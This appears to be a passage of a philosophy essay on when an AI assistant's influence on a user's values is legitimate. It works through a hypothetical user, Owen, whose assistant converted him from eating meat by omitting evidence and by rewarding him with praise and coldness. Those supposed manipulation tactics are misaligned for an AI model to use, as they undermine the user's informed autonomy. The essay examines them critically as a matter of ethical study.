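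Going back to Owen's January preferences would keep the assistant's influence out of the order. People readily give priority to earlier preferences in cases of temptation. At 1:00 someone wants to spend five minutes on social media, at 1:05 they want thirty, and at 1:31 they wish they had stopped after five. An app that cuts them off seems to serve them well, because the wish to stay is brief and they later disown it. If Owen's new view is also likely to fade, as most AI-induced shifts in policy attitudes did, the assistant has a reason not to cancel anything he can't easily restart.

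If old preferences always took priority, nobody could act on a change of mind, even a lasting one. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be a musician, then lost all interest and committed herself to physics. When a band and a university make her offers on the same day, her old ambition seems a poor guide, however long she held it.

Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the whole group, so it should use a weighted average of what the selves value. Pettigrew revises the test for nudges so that a nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted average favours it both before and after the nudge. He wrote about governments, but the same test can apply to an assistant that might argue with Owen about meat. The numbers here are invented.

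| | Value of a life with meat | Value of a life without meat |
|---|---|---|
| Owen before the conversations | 10 | 6 |
| Owen after them | 0 | 16 |

Suppose in January Owen gives three quarters of the weight to his present self and a quarter to the self he would become. A life without meat then scores (¾ × 6) + (¼ × 16) = 8.5. Keeping his current diet scores 10, so the persuasion fails the test. If he weights both selves equally, a life without meat scores 11 and the persuasion passes. By March he would approve of the persuasion in either case.

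A persuader could pass the test more easily by making converts more fervent. With the three-quarters weighting, the new Owen would only have to value a life without meat at more than 22. Pettigrew can answer that Owen sets the weights and may give little weight to a future self whose values seem alien to him. The persuader also has to know those weights, or have strong evidence of how Owen would set them, which Pettigrew accepts is hard to get.

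The treatment of past selves is harder to defend. Pettigrew thinks people should normally give every self some weight, and perhaps extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them. But he thinks they may give none to a self whose values they now find morally abhorrent, and his example is a past self who valued eating meat. So in March, Owen may give his January self no weight because the assistant's persuasion worked. Had the assistant talked a vegetarian into eating meat, the vegetarian self would probably have kept some weight, since few meat eaters find vegetarianism abhorrent. Short moral arguments can raise people's moral conviction within minutes, so a persuader who uses them may also remove the earlier self's weight. Applying the test before the conversations prevents this, but only if someone thinks to do it then.

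### What Owen would want after thinking it through

Another approach is to look for the view Owen would reach under ideal conditions. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's *volition*. Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish to be and had matured together, wherever those wishes agree.

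He names three things that make such a prediction less reliable. *Spread* is unpredictability in the result, *muddle* is self-contradiction, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If Owen changed his mind because he learned how farmed pigs actually live, the distance is short, since the January Owen would probably have agreed once he knew the same facts. If changing his mind took a year of moral philosophy, the distance is longer, and a different reading list might have led him to a different conclusion.

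That possibility underlies a common objection. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that idealization produces too many ideal selves to give a definite answer. An Owen who starts by reading about animal minds might give up meat, while one who starts with a summer on a well-run farm might not. *On the limits of idealized values* adds that idealization is circular, because deciding which Owen counts as ideal already requires values. It also objects that idealization makes Owen passive, when he may have to decide what to care about instead of waiting to discover what an ideal Owen would. According to the essay, ideal reflection probably cannot provide an authoritative standard without strong assumptions about how people's reflections would turn out.

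Defenders can consult many ideal selves instead of one. An article that crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong suggests using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different positions bargain. The article also argues that some versions of Yudkowsky's proposal may escape the usual objections because they use extrapolation to find out what people value, not to define it.

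Yudkowsky relies on caution. His AI would not guess when people's extrapolated wishes are hard to predict or contradict each other, and it would need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. For Owen, this favours a monthly order over a yearly contract or a permanent ban on meat. Yudkowsky also thinks that people helping one another should act only on wishes the other person would readily recognise as their own, and should defer to a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees.

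Somebody still has to predict what Owen would think. If the assistant tells him its own prediction, he may adopt it as his view. Similarly, the AI's profile in Yun and colleagues' study made one participant doubt his own answer.

### What makes a change legitimate

If Owen's preferences changed because of invented footage of farms, correcting his facts would undo the change. It wouldn't undo a change that the assistant produced by praising him whenever he skipped meat and responding coldly when he didn't, because he may not have acquired any false beliefs. Anyone who objects to this second kind of change has to object to how it was produced.

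A woman who suspects that she has been avoiding the subject of eating meat visits farms, reads arguments on both sides and then gives it up. A man gives up meat after joining a commune that keeps him away from his friends and short of sleep until he agrees. People who disagree about eating animals can still agree that her change was legitimate and his was not, because she, unlike him, directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it.

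Owen is somewhere between them. He started the conversations and could have closed the app, but he didn't know what the assistant was leaving out, so he had little chance to correct it.

Self-direction can't be the whole answer, because nobody chooses the family, friends and society that first shape their values. Many philosophers therefore ask whether people *endorse* their desires, which in Harry Frankfurt's influential version means wanting to have them. The March Owen easily meets this condition, since he is glad to be someone who cares about animals. But as Pettigrew points out, these higher-order wishes often change along with the desires they are meant to test. It is also unclear when a person must endorse a desire. Requiring endorsement only while they have the desire would count some addicts as autonomous, while requiring it beforehand would exclude many new parents.

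Other philosophers ask people to endorse the history of a desire as well as the desire itself. Gerald Dworkin requires them to reflect on how it formed. John Christman asks whether the person would have resisted the process had they paid attention to it, and doesn't accept the answer if the process has damaged their ability to reflect. To apply this to Owen, someone could show him the transcripts and the evidence the assistant omitted, then ask what he thinks of the assistant's methods.

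The father who is glad that his government blackmailed him seems to be a counterexample to this test too, but he might love his child and still condemn the blackmail. People can be glad of a result and object to how someone brought it about. Pettigrew draws this distinction for people who want to direct their own lives, mistakes included. They may be happy with a choice but wish no one had nudged them into it.

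Some people will sincerely approve of the methods as well. Pettigrew thinks it would still be wrong for a government to decide what its citizens come to want, just as it would be wrong to teach party propaganda in schools. He objects to the power involved, and suggests this objection may apply to any actor with great power over people's lives. On that view, a friend may talk Ana into supporting the station cameras, but the city's assistant should not campaign for them, even if she would thank it later.

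Circumstances can also shape people's values in troubling ways without a persuader. Jon Elster's example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call such wants *adaptive preferences*. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women who grew up without schooling, property or safety and came to expect nothing better. She argues that justice should depend on what people are able to do and be, because their satisfaction may only reflect how little they expect.

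Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, apply a similar argument to AI. They cite surveys in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said others often get jobs through personal connections. Fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational responses to bad institutions and warn that an AI trained to share them would help preserve those institutions. However, only the answers about bribery come close to measuring a preference, because the question about jobs measures what people see around them rather than what they approve of.

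Calling a preference adaptive risks letting outsiders dismiss whatever poor people say they want. It is more respectful to improve their options and ask again. If a woman still declines schooling once she could really have it, there is much more reason to respect her answer.

Attitude strength is a poor guide to nearly all these standards. Someone who is certain and morally convinced probably endorses their view now, so strength has some bearing on Frankfurt's test, but it reveals little about how they came to hold the view. The man from the commune may be more certain than the woman who visited farms, because he has heard only one side. Adaptive preferences can be very firm too, since the conditions that produced them often last for life. And someone may hold a view weakly because they are still reflecting on it, as the ideal-reflection view recommends.

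Yudkowsky's spread and muddle describe the result of ideal reflection, so the strength of a person's current preference doesn't measure them, even though they resemble uncertainty and ambivalence. Someone who is sure today might reach any of several conclusions after learning more, while someone who is torn might reliably settle on one.

### Should firm views outweigh tentative ones?

One argument for counting how strongly people hold their preferences is that a majority vote can approve a proposal that does more harm than good. Suppose a proposal would benefit 60 residents by one unit each and harm ten others by eight units each. It would pass by 60 votes to 10, despite doing 80 units of harm and 60 of good. Yudkowsky's proposal takes intensity into account, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He would also make it easier to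 block an agreement than to create one, which would give an intense minority more power to stop things than to impose them. Later in the same paper, he moves these rules out of the AI's starting design because he worries they would make its first version too hard to replace.

The objection from political equality is that laws bind everyone, so everyone has an equal claim to a say in them, however strongly they feel. Certainty and moral conviction are also weak evidence of what someone stands to lose. A resident who never takes the train may feel more strongly about the cameras than one who has twice faced robbers on the platform.

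Someone who favors giving stronger preferences more weight can rightly reply that equal votes don't guarantee equal concern, since ten people who face serious harm deserve more attention than a mild annoyance does. But rights and exemptions can protect them without giving them extra votes. The city could keep one entrance at each station free of cameras, or require a warrant before anyone searches the recordings. Such protections depend on the interest at stake, so they also cover people who mind being watched but hesitate to say so.

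Giving extra weight to moral conviction could be dangerous. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) reviews evidence from psychology and neuroscience that it can encourage dogmatism, intolerance and punishment of others, including vigilante violence. Once people see an issue as highly moral, they tend to become less willing to look for information that might correct them. They also resist exchanging moral values for money, which makes bargaining difficult. In the United States, both liberals and conservatives are more likely to share articles on highly moralized issues, even when the information is false.

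Weighting preferences by moral conviction would tend to favour the people least willing to compromise. It would also reward campaigners for turning practical disagreements into moral ones, which an AI could do on a large scale.

These findings don't justify giving people with strong moral convictions *less* weight. Decety and colleagues also credit moral conviction with the courage to oppose injustice at personal cost. A campaigner against racial segregation and a committed segregationist could both have chosen "very much" on Skitka's questions. Since the scale doesn't distinguish between them, equal votes are safer than giving high scorers more or less weight.

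Giving everyone an equal vote doesn't determine how an assistant should treat people who have no settled view. Pettigrew thinks a government may steer people who haven't decided what they want, but only with strong evidence that they would choose what it steers them toward if they considered the question. The evidence would almost certainly be statistical, for example that nearly everyone with similar characteristics who has thought about it has made that choice. Critics might say that this treats people as products of their characteristics, but Pettigrew replies that predicting that someone will prefer an hour of pleasure to an hour of pain doesn't deny their freedom to choose.

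That reply is less convincing for freedom and security, because people who have thought hard about them disagree. And if many residents used the same assistant before deciding, statistics about their choices would partly reflect the assistant's influence. Undecided residents should therefore get accurate information, time to think and a decision the city can reverse. They may also need the most protection, because in Park and colleagues' study, the people with the weakest value priorities were the least likely to turn down a chatbot's help.

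### Fixed baselines, moving targets and moral floors

A city could keep AI influence out of its target by always following the answers residents gave before they used AI, but those answers would contain the moral mistakes of their time. Yudkowsky notes that racially segregated buses were still within living memory when he wrote, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify later generations. Kazeev and Phan report that about 30% of adults worldwide think parents must use physical punishment to raise a child properly. Always following the earlier answers would keep that belief in the target even after the people who held it had abandoned it.

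A fixed baseline also leaves out everyone born after it is set. Children who grow up with AI will never have values formed before it. Within a generation, a city that followed the old baseline would govern many adults by their parents' views.

Tomašev and colleagues favour targets that adapt. In their model, an assistant keeps an estimate *M* of its user's values *V* and updates it at each step:

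new *M* = (1 − *λ*) × old *M* + *λ* × *V*

Here *λ* is the learning rate, and setting it to zero gives a fixed baseline. If a user's values move steadily by one point per step, the estimate eventually trails them by 1/*λ* points, which is ten points when *λ* is 0.1 and two when it is 0.5.

A fast learner also absorbs manipulation faster. Suppose a persuader suddenly shifts the user's values and the shift lasts. After three updates, the estimate has absorbed 1 − (1 − *λ*)³ of the shift, which is 27% when *λ* is 0.1 and 88% when it is 0.5. A lower *λ* delays good and bad changes equally, and no value of *λ* separates them, because the equation contains only the user's values, not the reasons they changed.

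The model also scores values by how well they fit a changing social environment. Tomašev and colleagues say that this is not an ethical claim and that resisting society can be morally necessary. The values of an early opponent of segregation would have fit their social environment badly, so a good fit is not evidence of moral progress.

Kanwal and Tran would instead govern how preferences change. Besides the limits described earlier, they propose a constraint called *inner coherence*. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broad values. An AI may pursue a person's wellbeing only if the conflict among these layers, added up over time, stays below a limit.

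Before January, Owen may have said that he loved animals while eating bacon every morning. An assistant could reduce that conflict by persuading him to give up bacon or by persuading him not to care about pigs, and the constraint doesn't favour either. A strict limit on such conflict could also block moral progress, which often begins by increasing it. Campaigners against segregation, for instance, showed people that it contradicted principles they already professed. Kanwal and Tran's separate rule against making people's beliefs less accurate helps more, because it at least excludes false reasons for changing.

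Kazeev and Phan think that some standards should not depend on preferences. They propose a minimum standard that an AI should aim for competence, meaning that it actually solves the user's problem, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means. Beyond that, it may adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements over values. It must be honest even when a lie would help, such as when exaggerating confidence in a treatment would make patients more likely to stick to it. Under this standard, an assistant could not deceive Owen into giving up meat, even if that would do a lot of good.

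Critics may object that nobody voted for this floor. Kazeev and Phan reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, so a legitimate procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. Critics may also object that the floor reflects Western culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but argue that each standard can be judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by whether the system's statements match what it represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone. This reply is strongest for accuracy but weaker for lawfulness, because a government can apply an unjust law predictably.

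The floor also excludes less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They expect it to stop an AI from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation. But hitting children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an AI could help a parent do it without lying or breaking the law. Evidence of harm shows that hitting is a bad way to raise a healthy child, but a parent may care more about obedience, and Kazeev and Phan leave the choice between contested goals to the user. Ruling out hitting requires a moral judgment about how adults may treat children, which the four standards don't contain.

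The floor would not settle Owen's order either, since people can be accurate, honest and law-abiding and still disagree about meat. His January answer is more useful here for comparison with his March answer than as a target. If he heard accurate arguments from both sides and could have walked away, the assistant should cancel the butcher's order, even though Owen would have objected in January. If he heard only facts chosen to convert him, he should hear the rest from someone else and then decide again. Until then, the assistant can stop buying meat, as he asks, and have the butcher suspend the order instead of cancelling it.
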